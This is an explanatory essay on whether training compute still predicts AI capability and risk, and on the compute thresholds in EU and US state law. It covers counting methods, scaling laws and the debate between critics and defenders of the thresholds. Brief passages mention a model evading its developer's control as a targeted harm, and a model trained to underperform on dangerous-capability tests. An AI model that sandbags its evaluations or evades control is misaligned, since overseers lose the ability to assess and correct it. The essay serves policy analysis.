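# Whether training compute still predicts what AI models can do and how dangerous they are

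## What training compute measures and what it is asked to predict

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. Since 2023 governments in Europe and the United States have used it to decide which models to watch most closely. A developer that uses more than a set number of operations to train a model takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, publishing safety plans or testing the model for dangerous abilities. Most of these duties don't apply below that number. Regulators use compute as a proxy for how much harm a model might do, which they cannot easily measure. They can measure compute, and models trained with more of it have generally been able to do more.

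Whether that still holds is in dispute. Critics of these laws point to models that match or beat others trained with more compute, and conclude that training compute has become too imprecise a guide for regulation. Defenders answer that the most capable models still come from the largest training runs, even if any fixed threshold goes out of date. Much of the disagreement is about what training compute is supposed to predict, which is hard to understand without knowing how developers calculate the figure.

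### How developers count

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with the Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI work. An A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, so one chip running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A thousand chips at that speed would take about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in European law. At half that speed, it would take two thousand chips.

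An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two ways to calculate total training compute. One, based on hardware, multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached in practice. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with a billion parameters took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. At half the chips' peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

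The other way requires no knowledge of the chips. For a large language model of the usual kind,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (the word fragments) in the training text, with repeats counted again. The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, so four more. Meta gives 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in a family it released in 2024. Hence

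6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Llama's training compute is almost four times the European threshold and well under half of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The Commission accepts any estimate that a provider honestly believes is accurate to within 30 percent, and an error of that size would not move Llama across either threshold.

A model's training compute depends on how much data it is trained on as well as how many parameters it has, though people on both sides use "large" to describe either compute or parameter count. The Commission's examples include a model of 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and a model of 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The second has less than a sixth of the parameters but took nearly twice the compute. A report that a small model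 has beaten a large one is therefore evidence against a compute threshold only if the small model was trained with less compute.

Many recent models use a mixture of experts design, which activates only some of their parameters for any given token. For these models, P should be the number of active parameters, since the inactive ones do no arithmetic. The choice of count can determine whether a model exceeds a legal threshold. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP if P includes only the active parameters, which is below the European threshold, but 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP if P includes all of them, which is well above it.

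### From compute to loss, and from loss to ability

Regulators settled on this quantity largely because of a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. In pre-training, the first and traditionally the most expensive stage, a language model learns to predict the next token in a great mass of text. Its loss measures how badly it does this. For each token in a text that the model has not seen, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm, and average the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3. When researchers train a series of models by the same methods with more and more compute, and divide that compute sensibly between parameters and data, the loss falls along a smooth curve. In the simplest version

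L(C) ≈ (C₀ / C)^α

where C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. Early work on language models put α near 0.05, which means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and the next tenfold increase by 11 percent of what is left. Later versions add a floor that no amount of compute can get below.

But people buy or fear a model because of what it can do, not because of its loss. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has nothing to do with chemistry or computer security, and a small change in the average can accompany a large change on a particular task, or none. The scaling laws themselves do not establish how loss relates to capabilities, and Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, claim only that improvements in loss "tend to correlate" with improvements in capabilities.

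The step has also become harder to take since developers began to put more effort into what follows pre-training. A post by Epoch AI, which tracks the resources going into AI, and contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1. Their best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o by further training in step-by-step reasoning. The score rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of a mathematics test called MATH. They estimate that the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and think that using the same amount for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. OpenAI has not published the figures that would settle this. The gains also include the effect of o1's longer reasoning on each answer, which uses inference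 compute (computation at the time of use) and is not counted in any training total. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, a FLOP at one stage of training can add far more ability than a FLOP at another, a difference that a simple total does not capture.

### The legal lines

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest of the lines that bring special duties. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model belongs to the class "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how a provider can contest this. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and it may argue in the same notification that the model does not match the most advanced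 ones. If the Commission agrees, the special duties end. The Commission can also work in the other direction and designate a model that falls below the line but has equivalent capabilities or impact. In Europe, then, the number decides who has to start the argument. (The Commission also uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that something is a general-purpose model at all.)

Three American states have set their threshold at 10^26 operations, a figure that first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been rescinded. California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July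 2026, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* lists it as also taking effect on 1 January 2027.

The legislatures wrote nearly identical definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because this is a definition, unlike the European presumption, a developer cannot avoid it by showing that its model is not very capable, and a highly capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside it. The higher threshold also covers fewer models. In July 2026 the Mondaq summary put the number above it at "only a handful", with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

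### What goes into the total

A compute threshold means little until someone decides which operations count toward it. The Commission has addressed this in some detail. The three state laws cover it in one sentence, which counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer.

| Compute spent on | European Commission guidelines | California, New York and Illinois |
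|---|---|---|
| The original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating training data that stays private | Counts, including samples thrown away | No express rule |
| Generating training data open to the public | Does not count | No express rule |
| Training a teacher model | Does not count | No express rule |
| Training reward models | Does not count | No express rule |

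The annex does not name reinforcement learning, so the European entry for it is based on a general rule that providers should include any compute that contributes directly to changes in the model's parameters. The total excludes compute for reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, because they are separate models, even though Epoch AI's post describes training and running them as requiring substantial compute.

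The rule on teachers has the largest consequences. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student inherits much of the teacher's ability, which is one reason some small models are so good. Suppose a developer uses a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens of private text, then trains a student of 8 billion parameters on them. By the 6PD formula, the student's own training takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Writing the text takes two operations per teacher parameter per token, or about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission would count both, but not the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher. The student's total would be less than a tenth of the European threshold, although the student depends on a teacher whose training used almost four times the threshold.

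New York's legislators at first wrote a rule for this problem. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than five million dollars. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed that article and adopted California's definition, without mentioning distillation. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois act uses the same 10^26 definition, which again includes material modifications.

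People disagree about whether to count compute used after pre-training. Heim and Koessler thought it should not be counted, because researchers had fitted the scaling laws to pre-training compute alone, fine-tuning usually used about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and developers fine-tune the same model so many times that they would never stop measuring. Yet Heim and Koessler also report that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If a stage that adds 1 percent to the compute helps as much as a fivefold increase, the total misses that gain even when it includes the stage.

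According to Epoch AI's post, the compute that developers put into reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pre-training, and could soon make up most of the total. A 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre by Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommends counting by default all computation that directly updates the parameters of the model a company deploys. That now seems the better rule because it includes reasoning training, although a FLOP of reasoning training is still not equivalent to a FLOP of pre-training.

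Research databases do not follow the legal rules exactly either. Much of the statistical work in this field relies on estimates from Epoch AI, which adds pre-training and post-training compute together but leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. A discrepancy of this size is within the Commission's 30 percent tolerance. It could matter for a model close to a threshold, but it hardly matters when comparing models whose compute differs by a factor of ten or a hundred.

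### Three questions in one

People who ask whether training compute "still works" may be asking any of three things:

1. Does FLOP rank models that came out at about the same time?
2. Does a given number of FLOP mean the same capability in different years?
3. Does capability, so far as compute predicts it, track risk?

The answers can differ, which is easier to explain with some notation. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from each FLOP given its methods and data, relative to a reference point. Effective compute is A × C, where C is training compute, and to a first approximation it determines what a model can do.

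How well training compute ranks models of the same period depends on how much A varies between developers. If the leading companies use ten times as much compute as their followers, and the best methods are only twice as good as the average ones, the ranking by FLOP will be nearly right. If the methods also differ by a factor of ten, it may not be. A regulator who wants a list of the current leaders needs only this ranking. Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to mark a fixed level of capability.

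Training compute is much less reliable for marking a fixed level of capability than for ranking models from the same year, because A grows for every developer. Suppose, for illustration, that A doubles every year. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would then take about 1.3 × 10^24 in 2026, so a model could have it while falling far below a threshold that once caught it. Compute could still have ranked the models within each year perfectly. When a new model overtakes an older one that used more compute, it therefore shows that the same amount of compute now produces more capability, but it does not by itself show that compute fails to rank models from the same period.

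Lawmakers expected that compute thresholds might need updating. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the European threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, citing algorithmic improvements as a reason. The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets it at 10^25. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model.

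Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its aim. Better methods are a reason to lower it if the aim is to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, but the growth of the largest training runs is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models. The European text leans towards the second aim, since the Commission describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a standard that rises whenever someone releases a better model.

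Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm. The state laws target specific harms, including expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control, if any of these could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. How likely such an event is depends partly on what a model can do. It also depends on who can get hold of the model, what safeguards surround it and how well the rest of society can defend itself, and a count of operations measures none of these. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators accept that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and may need a further law.

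## The case that compute has become too poor a guide for law

The best-known arguments against compute thresholds date from 2024, before any of the three American states had passed its law. Sara Hooker (2024), who at the time led the AI company Cohere's research lab, Cohere For AI, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that scientists understand the relation between compute and risk too poorly for a legislature to write a number into law. The policy writer Dean Ball argued the same year in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that a threshold would not last because companies already want to reach the same ability with less compute. Both also objected that developers can add ability to a model after its training ends, and this objection has become more pressing since.

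### No known jump in risk

Hooker argues that a government must first estimate the size and source of a risk, then choose a proportionate response. She thinks compute thresholds fail at the first step. None of the policies she examined explained its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and she found no clear scientific support for either. Larger models do tend to produce more toxic text and to memorise more of their training data, which can then leak. But these effects appear far below both thresholds, so they don't justify setting a threshold at either level.

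This premise is about whether compute tracks risk. Researchers could test it by running the same dangerous-capability tests on models across a wide range of compute and looking for a sharp change in the results. The direct reply is that a threshold doesn't need one. Hooker counts speed limits among the fixed thresholds that work, and they don't mark a speed at which crashes suddenly become likely. The European Commission's reasoning didn't depend on a sharp change either. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a Cohere policy primer that draws on Hooker's essay, quotes the Commission, whose concern was that nobody yet understood the models above the threshold well enough.

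Hooker also argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. The ability to write code has followed a fairly regular curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. Each data point is a whole model, so researchers often fit their curves to fewer than a hundred points. Legislators need these curves extended well beyond the data, where small errors in the fit grow.

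Researchers do have a way of getting from loss to ability. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, describe forecasts in two steps, the first from compute to loss and the second from loss to accuracy on a task. The second step typically uses an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−b(L₀ − L))) + d

where L is the loss and a, b, d and L₀ are constants that researchers fit to existing models. While L is well above L₀, accuracy barely moves. As L falls past L₀, accuracy climbs steeply and then levels off, so a smooth fall in loss can produce what looks like a sudden new ability. But suppose every existing model is still on the flat part of the curve, as would be the case for a dangerous ability that none of them has. Many values of L₀ then fit the data about equally well, and nobody can tell from the fit when the climb will start.

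Hooker's premise is therefore strongest for the abilities that legislators most want to anticipate. It counts against using a FLOP threshold to mark a particular ability, but much less against using FLOP to sort existing models, which only requires getting their order roughly right.

### Why the same compute buys more each year

The relation between compute and performance also changes over time, and Hooker gives three causes. Cleaner data lets developers reach the same performance with a smaller training set, and so with less compute. Stages after pre-training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, add a lot of ability for little extra compute. New architectures change how much a model gains from scale, as convolutional networks did for images and transformers did for language. She expects another change of architecture, because today's networks are inefficient. They learn common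 patterns early and use much of any added scale to learn rare ones, since ordinary training minimises average error, to which rare cases contribute little.

Her main evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Among models with up to 13 billion parameters, the average of the best daily scores rose from 38.59 to 77.15 percent in about two years. Because the size limit applies to parameters and not to compute, the rise combines better methods with an unknown amount of extra training.

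Hooker mostly describes growth in algorithmic efficiency, or A, which need not change the ranking of models released at the same time. But she thinks small models beat larger ones too regularly for anyone to rely on that ranking, and her examples include Llama 3 8B beating Falcon 180B. Comparing models released at the same time by their training FLOP would test this claim.

There is some reason to expect that the developers with the most compute also have the highest A. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more at larger scale. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design makes a training run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Where improvements follow this pattern, they widen the lead of the developer with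 the most compute.

### Risk that a count of operations leaves out

Suppose two developers train models with the same number of FLOP, but only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests. A compute threshold puts both models in the same class, although the one trained to refuse is much less risky. Cohere treats this problem as separate from whether compute predicts capability. Even if compute predicted capability perfectly, risk would still depend on the contents of the training data, the safety training and where people used the model. Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage, when the same wattage might go to a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

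*The LLM Mirage* (2026) applies the objection to weapons. Whether anyone turns an AI system into a weapon depends on their intent and circumstances as well as the system's capability, so a single number will miss some harmful systems and catch some harmless ones. How often it makes these errors can be measured, but only with data on harm as well as capability.

Defenders accept most of this but reply that the threshold only decides which developers must assess their models. Those assessments examine safety training, among other things, so a regulator can hardly use safety training to decide whom to assess. Cohere itself concedes that compute thresholds are not "entirely without merit".

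Two other complaints from 2024 are now outdated. One was that the thresholds applied to almost no existing model, which Hooker took as a sign that governments were neglecting present harms for speculative ones. Llama 3.1 405B passed the European threshold that year, and by July 2026 a handful of models had passed 10^26. The other complaint was that no law specified how to count training compute. The Commission's 2025 guidelines now settle much of that for Europe, but the state laws still leave a good deal open.

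Hooker's example of a badly placed threshold is the separate one that President Biden's executive order set, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model had already used six times that much compute without seeming any more dangerous than its predecessors, and a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

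### What Hooker would use instead

Hooker recommends replacing the fixed threshold with one that adjusts itself. Regulators would rank each year's models and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. The ranking would use an index of several measures, including tests for whichever risks the government says it is worried about, and compute would be at most one of them. Regulators could rank each type of model separately, so that biological models were not compared with general chatbots. They would also need a standard way of counting FLOP. She points out that governments use similar thresholds elsewhere, such as the European Union's at-risk-of-poverty line, which is set at 60 percent of median income and so moves as incomes do.

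Hooker's statistical argument for this proposal is weaker than the proposal itself. She writes that fixed thresholds work for quantities with a stable, roughly normal distribution, such as birth weight, whereas the distribution of compute is heavily skewed and keeps shifting. The shifting matters more than the skew. A threshold for low birth weight works because a given weight means much the same for a baby's health from one decade to the next, and it would work as well if weights were skewed. Training compute for frontier systems, however, has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, the leading training runs would have grown sixteenfold in the two years after Hooker's essay, while the European threshold did not change.

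A percentile threshold also has problems. The number of models it covers depends on how many are counted. A 5 percent cutoff would cover 10 models out of 200 but 250 out of 5,000, even though releasing thousands of small models doesn't make the large ones more dangerous. Test scores are also available only after training, whereas a developer can estimate FLOP beforehand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that some systems, such as those trained on particular kinds of data, might have dangerous abilities but score poorly on general benchmarks. Hooker's specialised tests could find some of these systems, but someone would first have to run them on a great many models, which a simple initial filter would avoid.

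In 2024 Hooker called the relation between compute and performance uncertain, but in a 2026 interview with The Indian Express, *‘Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans’*, she said that "scaling laws are broken now" because the transformer architecture no longer benefits from added scale. According to a summary by DAIR.AI Academy, her later paper, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, relies on much the same comparisons of small and large models as the 2024 essay, and adds that future progress will come from inference compute, synthetic data that developers can shape as they go, and better interfaces between people and AI.

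This claim is bolder than the one in her essay and has different consequences for the law. If extra compute had stopped adding capability, FLOP could no longer be used to rank the capabilities of even models released in the same month. Hooker also has a financial stake in the claim. Observer's *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.’s Conventional Wisdom* (2026) reported in February that her new company, Adaption Labs, is betting that efficient learning methods will produce better models than sheer quantities of data and energy. In the same article, she predicted that no frontier lab would quadruple the size of its model over the next year. That prediction is testable, though outsiders will struggle to check it if "size" means parameters and the labs keep their counts private.

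Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already responded to similar reports that scaling was "hitting a wall", in a comment reproduced by Willison (2024). Clark agreed that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but he thought scaling was continuing if one also counted the compute used after training. This is a reasonable defence of scaling, but it is awkward for thresholds based on training compute, because they leave out that later use.

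### A cost that companies want to cut

Ball accepts that governments need some simple measure before they can manage a complicated industry, but he argues that compute is the wrong kind of measure to last. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, regulates banks differently according to how much capital they hold. Such a rule creates distortions, but banks generally want to grow, so staying small to avoid stricter regulation conflicts with their own aims. Compute costs money, so a company that can get the same result with less of it will do so even without a law, and a threshold gives it another reason to cut back.

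He sees this pressure at both ends of the industry. Startups, universities and Chinese companies subject to American export controls have little compute and must economise. The largest companies have a great deal, but they can save millions of dollars by cutting their very large bills by a small percentage. Some of the methods need almost no training. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, merged existing open models into a new one that scored better than each of them.

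Ball is right about the incentive, but it lowers the compute needed for a given result, not necessarily the total used. A company that halves the compute needed to reach some level of ability can use less compute or train a better model. The leading companies have trained better models and increased their total compute as well. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to fivefold each year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Multiplied together, these estimates imply that effective compute has grown eight- to thirtyfold a year.

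The same estimates show how quickly a fixed threshold could stop covering models with a particular ability. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, in three years it would take about 1.3 × 10^25 at the slow end of the range, still above the European threshold, and about 5 × 10^23 at the fast end, far below it. Ball's premise is therefore a serious problem for a threshold meant to mark a fixed capability, but much less of a problem for ranking models released around the same time.

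Companies should be most likely to avoid a threshold deliberately when their planned training run is just above it. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could escape the state laws by cutting its compute by about 10 percent, whereas one planning 10^27 would have to cut 90 percent and would probably lose its place among the leading developers. If companies are doing this, an unusually large number of models should fall just below the thresholds, which anyone with good compute estimates could check.

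Ball then argues that because compute keeps getting cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more of the industry each year, including small companies that cannot easily bear the burden. If legislators raise the threshold to spare them, it will cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities below the threshold. He thinks a rule that covers only the largest companies adds little, because they already take safety seriously.

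The dilemma is a strong objection to a law meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, but a much weaker one to a law meant to cover only the most advanced models. The second kind of law gives early warning only until smaller developers catch up, and researchers can measure how long that takes. Ball's confidence in the largest companies is a judgement about their conduct, which no study of compute could settle. California, New York and Illinois have since chosen not to rely on that judgement.

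In 2024 he preferred to keep reporting requirements for the largest training runs and stop using compute to trigger heavier obligations. He wanted governments to adapt existing law, speed up voluntary technical standards and develop common methods of safety testing. In a later essay, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he conceded that thresholds were "a perfectly reasonable approximation" for the models that the four largest companies would train over the next couple of years. Many defenders of thresholds make a similar claim. The remaining disagreement is about how long the approximation will hold and how burdensome a duty it can support.

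The later essay also raises an enforcement problem. Developers are learning to spread one training run across several data centres. Some proposed rules would require data centres to check the identity of any customer who uses enough compute to train a large model. A customer could split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among four sites, so that each handled only 3 × 10^25. A law that counts the total for each model would still cover the run, but the regulator would have to learn of it from the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the jurisdictions it compared had an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

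### Ability added in use

A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but people can still get more out of the model by letting it reason for longer, taking the best of many answers, or giving it documents and tools. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a common pattern in which each tenfold increase in inference compute adds about the same number of points to accuracy. Hooker cites gains from such techniques in the same five- to twentyfold range that Heim and Koessler report, although her list includes distillation. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found no duty tied to inference in the European, American and British regimes it surveyed. It suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability which takes 10^26 training FLOP when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model could sample and reason at length. If this is anywhere near right,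 training FLOP are a poor guide to what a model can do in use, and even the ranking of models from the same period could fail where one developer spends much more on inference than another. The direct reply is that the developer with the best trained model can buy inference too, and that a developer who uses inference to make up for a weaker model pays again for every answer. Researchers can test whether the ranking changes by giving models with different training totals the same inference budget. Ansari still regards training thresholds as a useful first screen and would add rules for inference.

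## The case that compute still finds the models that matter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of the criticism. But regulators have to choose which models to examine before anyone has examined them, and defenders argue that no other measure is as good for making that choice. Heim and Koessler, writing partly in reply to Hooker, complain that her essay lacks nuance about what the thresholds are for. They think a threshold should be a cheap initial filter that selects models for a closer look, without determining what anyone should do about them.

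### What a first filter needs

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, using only the planned design and the amount of data, which it has to settle anyway before committing tens of thousands of chips. The timing matters because some precautions have to be in place during training. Tests carried out after training can't prevent someone from stealing the model's parameters during the run, but a developer who knows that a run will exceed the threshold can tighten security before it starts.

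Tests of what a model can do come too late for that. Heim and Koessler regard such tests as a closer guide to risk than compute, but a bad way to decide which models to examine. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score. Testers who find no dangerous ability may have failed to bring it out. A developer could also train a model to do badly on these tests without making it less useful. Test questions also sometimes leak into training data, and there is no agreed point in a model's development at which to test it, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 law journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, written mainly at the Institute for Law & AI.

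Compute is harder to game because, with the same methods, a developer who trains with fewer FLOP gets a weaker model. Better methods lower the compute needed, but Heim and Koessler count this as ordinary progress, not evasion. Their argument works for a company that trains its best model from scratch. It is weaker for distillation, because a student model's total leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, although the teacher's developer will often have had to report it. Pistillo and colleagues mention that developers could also evade the threshold by combining several models that each fall below it.

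Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold can spare small developers. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, and for 10^25 about $7 million. They assumed a price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, which they called optimistic, and left out salaries and earlier experiments. No university will cross 10^26 by accident at that price. But this protection weakens as computation gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so the $70 million run would cost less than $10 million after a little over six years. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, addressed this by also requiring that the compute had cost more than $100 million.

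Finally, outsiders can in principle check how much compute was used to train a model without seeing its data or design. Cloud companies already record how many hours each customer uses their chips for billing. For now, though, regulators still depend on what developers tell them, and Pistillo and colleagues concede that a threshold is ineffective if the regulator can't find out who has crossed it.

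### Filter first, test afterwards

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published the month after the veto, explains why regulators need a filter. It is about "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that no model has yet but some may soon have, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. Regulators can't list the models with an ability that doesn't exist yet, so they have to guess where it will appear. The essay suggests looking at the largest training runs, because frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute". Anyone with good compute estimates can check that claim.

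The essay gives the example of a threshold between the compute used to train GPT-4 and the larger amount its author expected for GPT-5. Developers would test every model above it for dangerous abilities, and governments would restrict only the models whose tests gave cause for concern. If the tests found nothing, governments could raise the threshold and wait for the next generation. Nobody has to know in advance how much compute a dangerous ability takes, which partly answers Hooker's objection that the numbers in the laws lack scientific support. However, the procedure works only if the ability doesn't first appear in a model below the threshold.

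Transformer contrasts this with testing every new model directly, which would require thousands of expensive evaluations of models that almost certainly pose no such risk, and would burden startups most. This is a good argument against having no filter, but a weaker one against Hooker's proposal, which also narrows the set of models before anyone examines them closely.

Heim and Koessler propose that the cruder the measure that triggers a duty, the lighter and easier to reverse the duty should be. They think crossing a compute threshold can by itself justify requiring a developer to notify the regulator, test the model, assess its risks and take a few precautions, such as securing its parameters, so long as the developer may drop the precautions if they prove unnecessary. Any further duties should depend on the test results. They compare this to the European Union's Digital Services Act,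 which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they create. Having that many users is a reasonable ground for requiring an assessment, even though it doesn't make a platform harmful.

The European presumption, which a provider can contest, fits this rule better than the later American definitions, which a developer cannot.

Pistillo and colleagues likewise want the threshold to be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". They would consider a lower threshold for models with published parameters, because other people can train such a model further and nobody can recall it. They also suggest a safety margin for improvements made after training, which they report can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. A regulator worried about what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can do would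 have to set the threshold at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to allow for a thirtyfold gain, and would then have many more models to scrutinize.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Ball argued that a threshold can't last because the compute needed for any given result keeps falling. The defenders' main reply is *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). (Heim also co-wrote the two papers that make the case for a filter, so their agreement with this one is not independent support.) The reply starts from how quickly costs fall. Training a program to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

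They trace the fall to two causes. Better chips perform more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from each operation. If a developer invests i dollars in compute, then

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h turns dollars into operations, f_a turns operations into performance, and p is the performance of the finished model. Both functions rise over time, which has two consequences:

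- **Access effect:** a given level of performance takes less money each year, so more developers can reach it.
- **Performance effect:** a given amount of money buys more performance each year, so every developer can go further, including those who spend the most.

Ball's objection mostly concerns the access effect. To show what the performance effect adds, Pilz and colleagues imagine an ability, X, and three kinds of developer: a very large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to, then the company and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has moved well beyond X and may already have discovered another dangerous ability, Y.

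So a new dangerous ability should appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and spread later. A government that watches those developers gets some warning, which it can use to prepare for when many people have the ability. For instance, a leading model might find flaws in important software, so that engineers can repair them before weaker models can exploit them. The paper offers less hope for biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for something that a slightly weaker one helped to design.

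Their argument assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers share improvements equally, and that people can use only models they trained themselves. None of these assumptions is quite true. The largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and have become more secretive about their methods, and both widen their lead. But if a leading developer publishes its model's parameters, or someone steals them, others get its abilities at once without any training compute, and the warning period disappears even though the ranking by compute was right.

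Specialised models are another exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same period. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities, though not all, to appear first in general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler doubt that a compute threshold makes sense for biological tools, because one low enough to cover them would also cover a great many developers.

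Better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable, while cheaper chips only let more developers afford to cross a legal threshold set at that level. Article 51 gives "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason for amending the European threshold, and Heim and Koessler suspect that its drafters confused hardware improvements with algorithmic ones.

### When a ranking by FLOP holds

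The notation used earlier gives an exact condition for the defenders' argument. Write E for effective compute, so that

E = A × C

with A for algorithmic efficiency and C for training compute, as before. If two developers have the same efficiency at a given time, then

E₁ / E₂ = (A × C₁) / (A × C₂) = C₁ / C₂

and A cancels out. It makes no difference whether A has grown tenfold or a thousandfold since the legislature passed the law. The model with more FLOP is still the more capable one.

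A fixed threshold leaks all the same, because an ability that needs effective compute E* takes only E*/A operations to train.

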